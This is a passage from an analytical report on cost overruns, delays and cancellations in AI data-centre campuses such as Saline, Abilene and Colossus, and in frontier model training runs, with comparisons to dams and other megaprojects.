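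Oracle also had a reason to give a high value, because it was asking to pay half the normal property tax for 12 years and a larger approved value meant a larger saving. Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026) put the saving at $147 million a year on $43 billion, and under $20 million a year on $4.8 billion. The township board approved the break on the lower value on a Tuesday in July, but by that Friday its lawyers had persuaded it that the settlement required the full amount, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026). Lee's *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement* (2026) described the $4.8 billion in its headline as the original project cost, which would imply an overrun of nearly 800 percent.

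It is less clear what the $56 billion figure includes. Bridge Michigan used it in June for the whole complex, a month before Oracle gave its lower figure, so the two probably cover different things. Part of the difference may be a battery installation, announced at $2 billion, that Oracle is paying for and the local utility will own.

The schedule has held so far. Oracle (2025) expected full construction to begin in the first quarter of 2026, and it did. By June all the buildings were under construction and the first was nearly complete, according to Connect CRE's *Oracle, OpenAI Begin Construction on Michigan Data Center Campus*. The companies plan to finish at the end of 2027 and start operations early in 2028, so it is too early to measure a delay in either.

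### Abilene

The planned capacity of the first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, grew proportionally more than its announced funding. In October 2024 the developer, Crusoe, announced a $3.4 billion joint venture for two buildings with about 206 megawatts. In March 2025 it added six buildings, for a total of 1.2 gigawatts, and expected to have power for them by mid-2026. Two months later it said funding for the whole campus had reached $15 billion.

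The 341 percent increase, from $3.4 billion to $15 billion, is a scope change, because capacity rose almost sixfold. The cost per megawatt fell from about $16.5 million to $12.5 million, and the funding figures show no sign of an overrun on the original two buildings.

The computers are again paid for separately. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene, which would bring the campus's total cost to roughly $55 billion. Epoch AI's cost model gives about $31 billion for the site, including $21 billion for computers. The contract is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Oracle is paying nearly twice the usual price or the $40 billion covers more than the model's $21 billion. An analyst who compared the two totals could mistake the difference of roughly $24 billion for a saving.

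Tax records don't establish the actual cost either. Que Onda Magazine's *Oracle Seeks Lower Tax Bill on Massive Texas Data Center* reports that Oracle committed to invest at least $2.4 billion in return for local incentives, and later objected that the county's $200 million valuation of the first phase was too high. Oracle wanted a low value in this Texas dispute but a high one in Michigan, where it was applying for an exemption.

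Crusoe had planned to power the first two buildings in the first half of 2025, and satellite images show that both were probably in full operation by late September 2025. Epoch AI then forecast that the campus would pass one gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Abilene at 824 megawatts of IT power. That is about 1.15 gigawatts of facility power, nearly the full capacity of the eight buildings, which Epoch AI estimates at 147 megawatts each. The campus was therefore at most about five months behind Crusoe's plan, and may have been on time.

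### Colossus 1 and 2

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its two Memphis campuses unusually fast and published no full budget for either. Colossus 1 started up in August 2024 with about 100,000 chips, in a disused factory where xAI ran gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. The company then doubled the number of chips to 200,000, the figure in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Any rise in cost between those two points mostly paid for a larger cluster.

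The only widely quoted cost for Colossus 2 is $18 billion. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an anonymous analysis and so a weak source, pairs this figure with a capacity of 2 gigawatts and notes that it covers only graphics processors. The cost and capacity probably don't match, because at Bernstein's $13.7 billion per gigawatt, $18 billion would buy enough processors for about 1.3 gigawatts.

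Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power in late November 2026, which would cost about $36 billion on Epoch AI's model. That is twice the $18 billion, but the larger figure also includes networking, the rest of the servers, buildings and cooling. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the difference as a 100 percent overrun, and the Saline figures can be misread in the same way.

A year earlier, Epoch AI had expected Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, 12 months after construction began. It had also expected the site to reach the computing capacity of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips during 2026. The site passed a gigawatt, though the month is uncertain. In late November its computing capacity equaled that of 1.1 million H100s, about a fifth below the forecast.

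The table classifies the increases at the three sites.

| Increase | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saline, $7 billion to $16 billion | +129% | Same buildings; early figure too low or incomplete |
| Saline, $16 billion to $43 billion | +169% | Later figure includes the computers |
| Abilene, $3.4 billion to $15 billion | +341% | Eight buildings instead of two |
| Abilene, $15 billion to about $55 billion | +267% | Later figure includes the chips |
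| Colossus 1, 100,000 to 200,000 chips | +100% in chips | Larger cluster |
| Colossus 2, $18 billion to about $36 billion | +100% | Later figure includes everything besides the processors |

Only the first increase could be mainly a cost overrun, and even there nobody outside the companies knows what the first figure covered.

### How many campuses run late

Atif Ansar, who led the study of 245 dams, says in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine in ten data centres finish late and that the average delay is 34 percent. That delay would add about eight months to a two-year project, which he says "flirts with becoming a three-year" one.

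Ansar co-founded Foresight, which sells project-management software to data centre builders, and widespread delays are good for its business. The company drew on private records from the investment firms that finance construction. The article gives no sample size, dates or rule for choosing the original schedule, and it doesn't specify whether the 34 percent is an average over all the projects or only the late ones. The figures are believable because they resemble those for many other kinds of project, but outsiders can't check them.

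In November 2025, Epoch AI named five campuses that would probably pass one gigawatt of facility power during 2026. As a small independent test, the table compares those forecasts with the group's estimates a year later. The last column uses Epoch AI's usual assumption that facility power is 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for the others.

| Campus | Forecast month in 2026 | IT power, late November 2026 | Approximate facility power |
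|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | February | 946 MW | 1.3 GW |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville near Atlanta | March, borderline | 636 MW | 0.8 GW |
| Meta, Prometheus | May | under 473 MW | under 0.6 GW |
| Stargate, Abilene | July | 824 MW | 1.2 GW |

Three of the five campuses had passed a gigawatt by late November. Microsoft's seems to be at least eight months late in reaching it, and Meta's Prometheus at least six months late. But Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time, so Microsoft's campus may in fact have passed a gigawatt. Prometheus is spread over several sites, which the database may count separately. Its figure here is only an upper limit, inferred from its absence among the five largest campuses.

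These forecasts also came from outsiders who could already see the buildings going up. Delays measured from the companies' first schedules would probably be longer. Epoch AI lists a planned campus only if construction has begun and completion looks likely, so its database contains little information about projects that never start.

### How many are never built

The best evidence on abandoned projects comes from *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, by Federal Reserve economists Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025). They used construction-industry records of American data centres from 2003 to 2025 to study 1,711 projects whose fate was clear, and counted a project as abandoned if it had spent at least four years in planning without starting construction.

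| | All projects | Projects over $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 33% | 30% |
| Average time from plan to start | 11 months | 15 months |
| Average time from start to completion | 9 months | 20 months |

Reference classes of finished projects leave out plans that were never built. A forecaster who knows only that a data centre is planned should allow about a one in three chance that it won't be built. That rate has varied from about 20 to 45 percent between years, and most of the record comes from a period when far less was being planned. New plans averaged $7 billion a year from 2019 to 2022, compared with more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

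Brandsaas and colleagues used these averages to forecast national investment. Their simulation included every project in planning or under construction in September 2025 and gave each planned project a 33 percent chance of cancellation. They assumed that the remaining planned projects would start after the usual wait, with spending spread evenly until completion. Across 1,000 runs, investment reached an average annual rate of $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $240 billion to $450 billion. Much of that spread depends on whether a few giant projects such as Stargate are cancelled.

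Investment in 2027 would depend mainly on plans that nobody had yet made. Late in the year it would run at about $360 billion if new plans fell to a quarter of their recent rate, and at about $930 billion if that rate doubled.

So far, the short-term forecast appears to have been somewhat low. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That is roughly $440 billion a year, already above the average forecast for the following quarter, although the two measures do not count exactly the same equipment.

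Brandsaas and colleagues also found no strong tendency for the recorded values of projects to rise or fall during construction. If those values tracked true costs closely, the average overrun on data centres would be near zero. They may not, because values in an industry database are not audited final costs and can stay unchanged when nobody reports an update. Still, this is one of the few pieces of evidence from a large sample, and it doesn't suggest that data centre budgets routinely double.

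Robb (2026), in *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built*, reports a gloomier conclusion from the Uptime Institute, an industry body, that half of all planned data centres will either not go ahead or take longer than many expect. The headline leaves out the delays. Because delays are so common, the Uptime figure is compatible with a cancellation rate far below half, including the Federal Reserve's one in three.

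Robb also reports that developers cancelled 6 gigawatts of large projects in Georgia in the three months to September 2025. Cancelled capacity overstates how much construction was lost, because a developer can ask several utilities for power and build at only one of the sites.

### What causes the delays

A campus needs permission, power, buildings and chips before it can open. Companies work on all of these at once, so the opening date depends on whichever comes last.

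A project first needs permission, and local opposition can stop it at that stage. Tolomia cites the research firm Data Center Watch, which counted $64 billion in American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed. Planet Detroit reports a poll in which only 14 percent of Americans supported data centres in their communities. In September 2025, the Saline township board voted against rezoning the land. Related Digital sued, and the two sides settled in October, so the vote delayed the project by only a few weeks.

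Opponents then contested other approvals. Earthjustice and three other environmental groups asked a court to overturn the campus's electricity contracts, which the state regulator had approved in 48 days, and Michigan's attorney general filed her own appeal. If they win, the regulator may have to hold full hearings while construction is under way. WEMU's *Attorney challenges Saline Township tax break for Oracle's data center* (2026) reported that a local lawyer had also challenged the tax break, arguing that the township had skipped a required public hearing. That challenge is more likely to raise the project's costs than to delay its opening.

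A grid connection usually takes longer than permission. The developer applies to the utility, which studies whether its lines and power stations can handle the extra load and then builds whatever is missing. The property firm CBRE estimates that power constraints take two to six years to resolve, according to Fierce Network. Saline avoided most of this wait because its utility had spare capacity and Oracle agreed to pay for batteries.

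The connection also needs transformers, which convert the high voltage of transmission lines to the lower voltages the campus uses. In mid-2025 the average wait for a large one was 128 weeks, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that Tolomia quotes. That is more than 29 months, compared with about 21 for Saline's whole construction period. A builder on that schedule has to order transformers long before breaking ground, or find some that another customer no longer wants. The price matters much less than the wait. Large transformers cost 77 percent more than in 2019, but they make up only about 5 percent of a campus's budget, so the increase adds about 2 percent to the total.

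Some companies burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, as xAI did in Memphis, but they may face other delays. A handful of manufacturers make most large gas turbines, and they have long backlogs of orders. The turbines also need an air-quality permit and their own transformers to raise the voltage, and the average wait for these transformers was 144 weeks.

Chip shortages affect every campus at once. After a factory makes a processor, a specialised plant must mount it beside stacks of very fast memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Few plants can do this, and three companies make nearly all of the memory. Bernstein estimated that chip foundries and memory makers each receive about 3 or 4 percent of a campus's cost, but a shortage at either can leave a finished building empty. New packaging lines and memory factories take years to build, so paying more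 mostly changes which customers are supplied first.

Last, electricians and other skilled workers have to install everything. Epoch AI allows 150 days from when a building's roof is finished to when the building first operates, and longer if power or cooling is missing. Tolomia reports that the largest sites now need 4,000 to 5,000 workers at a time, up from earlier peaks of about 750.

The most expensive delay is one in which the chips arrive before the site has power. In Epoch AI's model, servers cost 24 percent of their purchase price a year, which spreads the price over their useful life and includes an allowance for the cost of capital. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus with $26 billion of computers loses about $520 million for every month they sit idle, and no construction budget would record this as an overrun.

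Ansar thinks delays come mainly from bad estimation rather than shortages, because builders know the waiting times for power and equipment and plan for faster delivery anyway. He is right that a schedule that assumed a one-year wait for a transformer was wrong from the start. But waiting times have lengthened since 2019, and some schedules that now look careless may have been reasonable at the time. Past delays are a good guide to how much to correct for habitual optimism, but they will understate future delays if shortages get worse.

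### Why higher capital-spending plans are mostly not overruns

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Quartz, and in spring 2026 analysts expected them to spend $600 billion to $700 billion that year. By October the companies' own plans came to as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). A raised spending plan does not by itself show that a company's data centres cost more than it expected.

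But a capital-spending plan covers whatever a company pays for in one year, at all of its sites, and the list of sites can change. Suppose a company begins the year planning to spend $100 billion. It then adds a campus, which costs $20 billion that year. A supplier delivers chips early, which moves $5 billion of payments from the next year into this one, and higher memory prices add another $5 billion. The plan rises by 30 percent to $130 billion, but only the $5 billion for memory resembles an overrun.

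Delays can even bring a company's capital spending for the year in under plan. If a campus falls six months behind, the company may not pay for its computers until the following year. Leasing also lowers the figure. Related Digital and its investors are paying for the Saline buildings, so the $16 billion does not appear as Oracle's capital spending during construction, however much the buildings end up costing.

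Overruns would show up more clearly in unit costs, which have been fairly steady. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, while the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. Planned spending for 2026 is about 79 percent above the four companies' 2025 total. If overruns explained most of that increase, each gigawatt would have become far more expensive, and the companies would have gained little new capacity for the extra money.

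## What a training run costs and how its budget goes wrong

A company's capital spending does not show what any one model cost to train, because the company uses the same chips for many runs and for serving customers. The amortised cost charges each run only for its share of the cluster's life, and energy and staff come on top:

cost of a run = purchase price × run length / useful life + energy + staff

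Suppose a cluster costs $30 billion, lasts four years and spends four months training one model. The run's share of the price is $30 billion × 4/48, or $2.5 billion.

Energy adds much less. If computers cost $26 billion per gigawatt, the cluster would have about 1.15 gigawatts of IT power. With 20 percent extra for cooling and electrical losses, and an average draw of three quarters of the maximum, it would use about 3,000 gigawatt-hours in four months. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $240 million. If a thousand researchers and engineers each cost $1 million a year, four months of their work adds $330 million, bringing the whole run to about $3.1 billion.

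The table shows how the $2.5 billion changes when something goes wrong. It leaves out energy and staff.

| What happens | Calculation | Run's share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 30 × 4 / 48 | $2.50 billion | – |
| The cluster costs 20 percent more | 36 × 4 / 48 | $3.00 billion | +20% |
| A six-month delay cuts its useful life to 42 months | 30 × 4 / 42 | $2.86 billion | +14% |
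| Both | 36 × 4 / 42 | $3.43 billion | +37% |
| The run takes six months instead of four | 30 × 6 / 48 | $3.75 billion | +50% |
| The run fails at the end and the company repeats it | 30 × 8 / 48 | $5.00 billion | +100% |

A construction overrun raises the cost of the run by the same percentage, but the company has to find $6 billion, of which only $0.5 billion is charged to this run. The delay shortens the chips' useful life only if they age while they wait, either because they are sitting in an unpowered building or because newer chips will replace them on the same date anyway. In that case it wastes $3.75 billion of the cluster's life, and most of that loss falls on later uses of the chips. Problems with the run itself can easily cost more than either the overrun or the delay.

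The accounting method can determine whether a delay makes a run look more expensive or cheaper. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that chips lose about 28 percent of their value each year as better ones appear, rather than spreading their price evenly over a fixed life. Under this method, the example run would cost about $3.2 billion if it started on the day the cluster opened. If the cluster first sat idle for six months, it would be worth only $25.5 billion, and the cost of the run would fall to $2.7 billion. The $4.5 billion in value lost during the delay would not appear in the cost of any model.

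### How outsiders estimate the cost

Companies seldom say what a run cost, so researchers work it out from the hardware. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most computation at the time. For each model, they estimated the chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran), multiplied them by the value a chip loses in an hour, and added the cost of networking and electricity. Google does not sell its own chips, so they had to estimate a price for those.

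The most expensive runs they found were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the amount charged to the run. On average, chips made up 44 percent of a run's cost, the rest of the servers 29 percent, networking 17 percent and energy 9 percent. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

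As a check, Cottier and colleagues repeated the analysis using cloud rental prices for chips. The growth rate hardly changed, at 2.5-fold a year, but the costs were about twice as high. They prefer the lower figures because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the estimated cost of any single run, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

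For four of the models, the estimates also cover the whole project, including experiments and research staff. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total, counting company shares as pay. GPT-4's hardware cost was roughly $40 million for the final run and $90 million for all of its development. "The cost of GPT-4" can mean either figure, and neither includes the building or the data.

Epoch AI's newer estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 246 million chip-hours and $490 million, about 12 times the figure for GPT-4. Renting the chips at about $2 per chip-hour gives the same total as adding the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of power. This agreement doesn't confirm the number of chip-hours, which both methods share and which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's vague public statements. If that number is 30 percent too high, both totals are also 30 percent too high.

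Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold in the 2024 study. The difference probably comes from the choice of models and years. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's chips, whose prices are the least certain, their estimate rose to about 3.0-fold. The computation used for frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020. That is consistent with 3.5-fold growth in cost, because performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2.

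### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4 and predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The calculation, for the 3.8 years after March 2023, is $40 million × 2.4^3.8 = $1.1 billion. The ends of their confidence interval give $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion, so the $1 billion forecast is a rough one.

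Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected this to happen sooner. He said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year, and up to ten billion within the next two years.

No public estimate supports Amodei's dates for billion-dollar runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database. Up to July 2026, the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices, or about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Amodei may have known of undisclosed runs, or may have been counting experiments as well, but anyone who took his dates literally would have expected billion-dollar runs too early.

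The 2024 trend has done better, although it is hard to judge because the database covers only some models. The trend projects a cost of about $310 million for July 2025, and Grok 4 cost well over that. For July 2026 it projects about $740 million, nearly twice the recorded maximum. But a year without a new record may just mean that no developer of a larger model released enough information to estimate its cost.

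Indirect evidence suggests that at least one company has now spent more than $1 billion on a training run. If the cost of the largest runs has grown between 2.4-fold and 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4, the most expensive run in December 2026 would cost between $1.7 billion and $2.9 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, and a tenth of that half to the final runs of released models, Anthropic would be spending about $2 billion a year on final runs, enough for one $1 billion run and several smaller ones. The forecast for 2027 was probably right or a little low, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

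### Hardware failures

The chips in a large run work in step, so one broken part can stop all of them. Engineers then replace the faulty server and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. The company pays for the repair time and for repeating any work done since the checkpoint.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024 and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most of them came from hardware problems. The chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, because Meta had automated most of the restarts.

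Larger clusters break more often. At the same failure rate per chip as Meta's cluster, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes. If each stop wasted 15 minutes, that run would lose about half its time, compared with about 8 percent for a run on Meta's cluster. Developers of very large models therefore have to save checkpoints faster, keep spare servers ready and let the rest of the cluster keep running when one part fails.

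None of this is an overrun if the planners allowed for it. A company that expects 90 percent useful time and gets 80 percent needs a run 12.5 percent longer than planned, which adds about $310 million to the $2.5 billion example. Failed restarts and slow repairs on a new type of chip could plausibly cause an error of that size, but doubling the cost would take a more serious problem.

### Repeated and abandoned runs

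The larger risk is a model that disappoints. OpenAI meant its Orion project to become GPT-5, and Microsoft, its biggest investor, expected the model by mid-2024. That December, Seetharaman (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that OpenAI had carried out at least two large runs, each lasting months. Each time, new problems appeared and the model fell short of researchers' hopes. A six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* repeats her main findings. OpenAI eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and kept the name GPT-5 for a later model.

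Without OpenAI's original plan, nobody can tell how much of the spending was an overrun. If OpenAI had budgeted for one run of that size and needed two, the cost doubled. But the first run may have been a smaller trial. According to TechSpot, it went more slowly than expected, which suggested that a full-scale run would take an extremely long time and cost more. A sensible budget would have included such a trial, because trials are meant to reveal these problems before the full-scale run.

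Meta abandoned Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, before releasing it. Fortune (2025) reported that senior executives blamed the team for the lack of progress, but also that Meta had never publicly committed to a release date, so outsiders cannot measure the delay against a schedule. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Analytics India Magazine, Meta made two changes partway through training that caused problems. Behemoth consisted of many specialised parts, with a router that sent each piece of text to a few of them. Meta changed the routing method, which disrupted how the parts specialised. It also switched from public web data to pages it had collected itself, and struggled to remove errors and duplicates from them. Both changes are comparable to altering a building's design after part of it has been built.

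The wasted computing was probably cheap by Meta's standards. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that gives a rough figure:

cost of the run = operations / (operations per chip-hour) × price of a chip-hour

Meta trained Behemoth on about 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, using 288 billion of the model's parameters for each one. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. That would take 58 million hours on a chip with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at a quarter of that speed. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $120 million. Under the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for chip speed and price, it would cost between $60 million and $290 million, less than half a percent of the $72 billion that Meta planned to spend on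 capital projects in 2025. Falling months behind competitors may well have cost Meta more than the run itself.

By the middle of 2023, OpenAI had also cancelled Arrakis, a model meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. Fortune (2023) reported that the model had not met expectations, but nobody has published its cost.

A failed run can even come in under budget if the company stops it early. The overrun formula assumes that the finished project is the one the company approved, but a developer approves a run hoping to reach a certain level of performance. Orion may have used exactly as much computation as OpenAI planned and still disappointed. It would then look like a success in a cost database, as would a railway that opened on budget but attracted too few passengers.

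Trouble at a few companies is also weak evidence about the whole field. Other methods and other companies made up for the runs that failed, and AI kept improving despite the delays to Behemoth, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus that SiliconANGLE (2025) described. An analyst quoted in that article had thought that AI development might be about to stall. In Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced that month.

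### Experiments before the final run

Most of a developer's research spending goes on work other than the final run. Developers try out ideas on small models, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of this spending went on the final runs of released models at three companies. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Total per dollar of final runs |
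|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |

The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, come from the documents they published when listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The shares of those totals spent on final training runs are less certain. About 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending was for one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

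All three totals are higher than the 2024 study suggests. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of its final run. The two measures differ because a company's research budget also covers work that never leads to a particular model, and experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does. Even so, a forecaster who multiplies the cost of the final run by two or three will probably underestimate what a developer has to spend.

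This also shifts attention to computing for everything except final runs, on which OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024. A 10 percent overrun there would have cost $450 million, almost as much as repeating every final run. Managers could easily hide such an overrun, since experiments have no natural end and a team that runs out of money can drop the ones it has not started.

### Training for longer

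Sometimes a company extends a run because the model is still improving. One extra month adds 25 percent to the example run, but the company gets a better-trained model, so the extra cost is a scope change. Epoch AI found that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. A forecaster who assumes that next year's runs will last as long as this year's could therefore underestimate costs even if every run goes to plan.

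The length of a run has a practical limit, because a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Suppose a run keeps the chips and methods it started with, and each year the company waits before starting multiplies what a month of training achieves by g. For a fixed finishing date, the best length is then 1 / ln g years. If g is 2, that is about 17 months. If g is 10, it is about five months, and a company that trained for a year would have done better to start later. Fast progress therefore limits how long a sensible developer will let a run continue, although managers who have already spent a billion dollars may be unwilling to stop.

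### No base rate for training runs

Almost no company publishes both the budget and the final cost of a training run, so there is no base rate for overruns. Nobody can say whether the typical run exceeds its budget by 5 percent or 50 percent, or whether one run in ten fails or one in three.

The known failures cannot fill the gap. Orion, Behemoth and Arrakis became public because people inside the companies talked to reporters, and those people had little reason to talk about runs that finished on time. Stock market filings have so far provided more information about total spending than about individual runs.

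A useful reference class would list every large run that a company started, including those it abandoned, with the chip-hours it approved and the chip-hours it used. Chip-hours would be better than dollars because they do not depend on how an accountant spreads the price of the cluster. The list would also have to record what the company wanted from the model, or abandoned runs would look like savings. Developers already track all of this, so the obstacle to compiling the list is that they keep the data secret.

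### Why the same performance gets cheaper

Frontier runs become more expensive while the cost of matching last year's models falls. Developers benefit from better chips and methods in both cases, but at the frontier they spend the savings and much more on additional computation. Suppose a frontier run costs $500 million today. Over the next year, performance per dollar improves by 49 percent, the computation in frontier runs grows fivefold, and better methods let developers reach today's performance with a third of the computation. The first two rates are Epoch AI's, and the third is an assumption.

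| What a developer trains a year later | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with the same methods | 1× | $336 million |
| A model that performs as well, with better methods | 0.33× | $112 million |
| A new frontier model | 5× | $1,678 million |

A headline could truthfully report that training costs had fallen by 78 percent or more than tripled.

The price of using models has fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

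The price in that example fell more than 700-fold in 18 months, far more than the typical rate of 13-fold a year, which would give about 47-fold. This matches the rest of Roodman and Bye's data, where the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

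Other researchers have found slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year and attributes it to competition as well as better hardware and algorithms. It also cites earlier results of about 25-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3-fold on another. The decline is beyond doubt, but its speed depends heavily on the test and on how recently a model first passed it.

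These prices are for answering questions with a finished model, and they include the seller's profit or loss. The cost of training a model to a fixed standard also falls, but part of the price decline comes from competition between sellers, which does not make training cheaper. A forecaster should therefore not divide a training budget by 13 for each year that passes.

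## Where AI clusters resemble dams and where they do not

No public base rate exists for overruns on training runs, and the few figures for AI campuses come mostly from interested parties. Forecasters therefore have to rely on data from other kinds of project, and large dams are among the best documented. Their record is useful only as far as AI campuses share the features that make dams late and expensive.

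| Feature | Large dam | AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Building time | About six years planned on average, 17 for Three Gorges | Typically 12 to 18 months, about 21 for Saline |
| Standard equipment | Mainly the generators; the wall is custom-built | Computers and networking, about two thirds of the cost |
| Ground conditions | Geology can force a redesign | A minor risk on most flat sites |
| Resettlement | 1.2 million people for Three Gorges | Little or none, but neighbours can block a site |
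| Use before completion | Little until the wall can hold back water | One building at a time |
| Who sets the estimate and gains if it is low | Agencies and utilities seeking approval | Developers seeking tenants and loans |
| Price of the main component | Construction work, which usually gets dearer | Computing, which gets about a third cheaper each year |
| Loss through delay | Lost electricity sales and extra interest | Lost sales and interest, plus about a quarter of the servers' price each year |
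| Chance of cancellation | Missing from the overrun data | About one in three before construction starts |

The figure for a campus's typical building time comes from the research firm Sightline Climate, as reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Local opposition affects the two kinds of project differently. At Three Gorges, resettlement accounted for all the growth in the fixed-price budget after 1994. The government could move people who were in the way, and the cost appeared in the accounts. A data-centre campus displaces few people, but its developer usually needs local consent. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters in dozens of American cities approved restrictions or bans on data centres, according to Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). A developer that loses such a vote has to build somewhere else. Opposition to a campus is more likely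 to end the project than to raise its cost, and overrun statistics leave out cancelled projects.

Delay is much more expensive for an AI campus than for a dam. Idle computers at a one-gigawatt site cost about $520 million a month, so an owner whose chips are about to arrive could sensibly pay an extra 20 percent, or about $2.4 billion, for the buildings and power equipment to avoid a five-month delay. Some cost overruns on AI campuses may therefore come from owners deliberately paying to build faster, which is seldom worthwhile for a dam.

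### The case for using megaproject rates

People planning a new kind of project tend to think they can learn little from older ones. Flyvbjerg calls this uniqueness bias, and in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) he traces it to new technology and non-standard designs, which make a project look more different from others than it is. AI companies are likely to make this mistake.

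In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked managers to rate how unique 219 IT projects were on a scale from 1 to 10. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point on the scale was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher. At that rate, a project rated 10 would overrun by about 45 percentage points more than one rated 1. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from about 1 to 9 percentage points per step, and the ratings had no significant relation to delays.

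The managers gave their ratings after the projects had finished, so some may have called a project unique to excuse its overrun. Others may have been right, and unusual projects may be harder to estimate. Either way, a manager's belief that a project is exceptional is no reason to forecast a smaller overrun.

An older Rand Corporation study of 44 pioneering chemical plants found that they had cost more than twice their initial estimates. A year after start-up, 21 of them were producing less than three quarters of their design output, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues in their paper on delusion and deception. The owners, which included 3M and DuPont, were large industrial companies spending their own money. If an AI cluster really is unlike anything built before, it may likewise cost more and deliver less than planned.

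The second argument is that promoters gain from optimistic announcements, even when projects are privately financed. In 1987 Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Its share price more than tripled before the overruns emerged a year and a half later. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the final cost at double the forecast. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) cites an increase of 59 percent.

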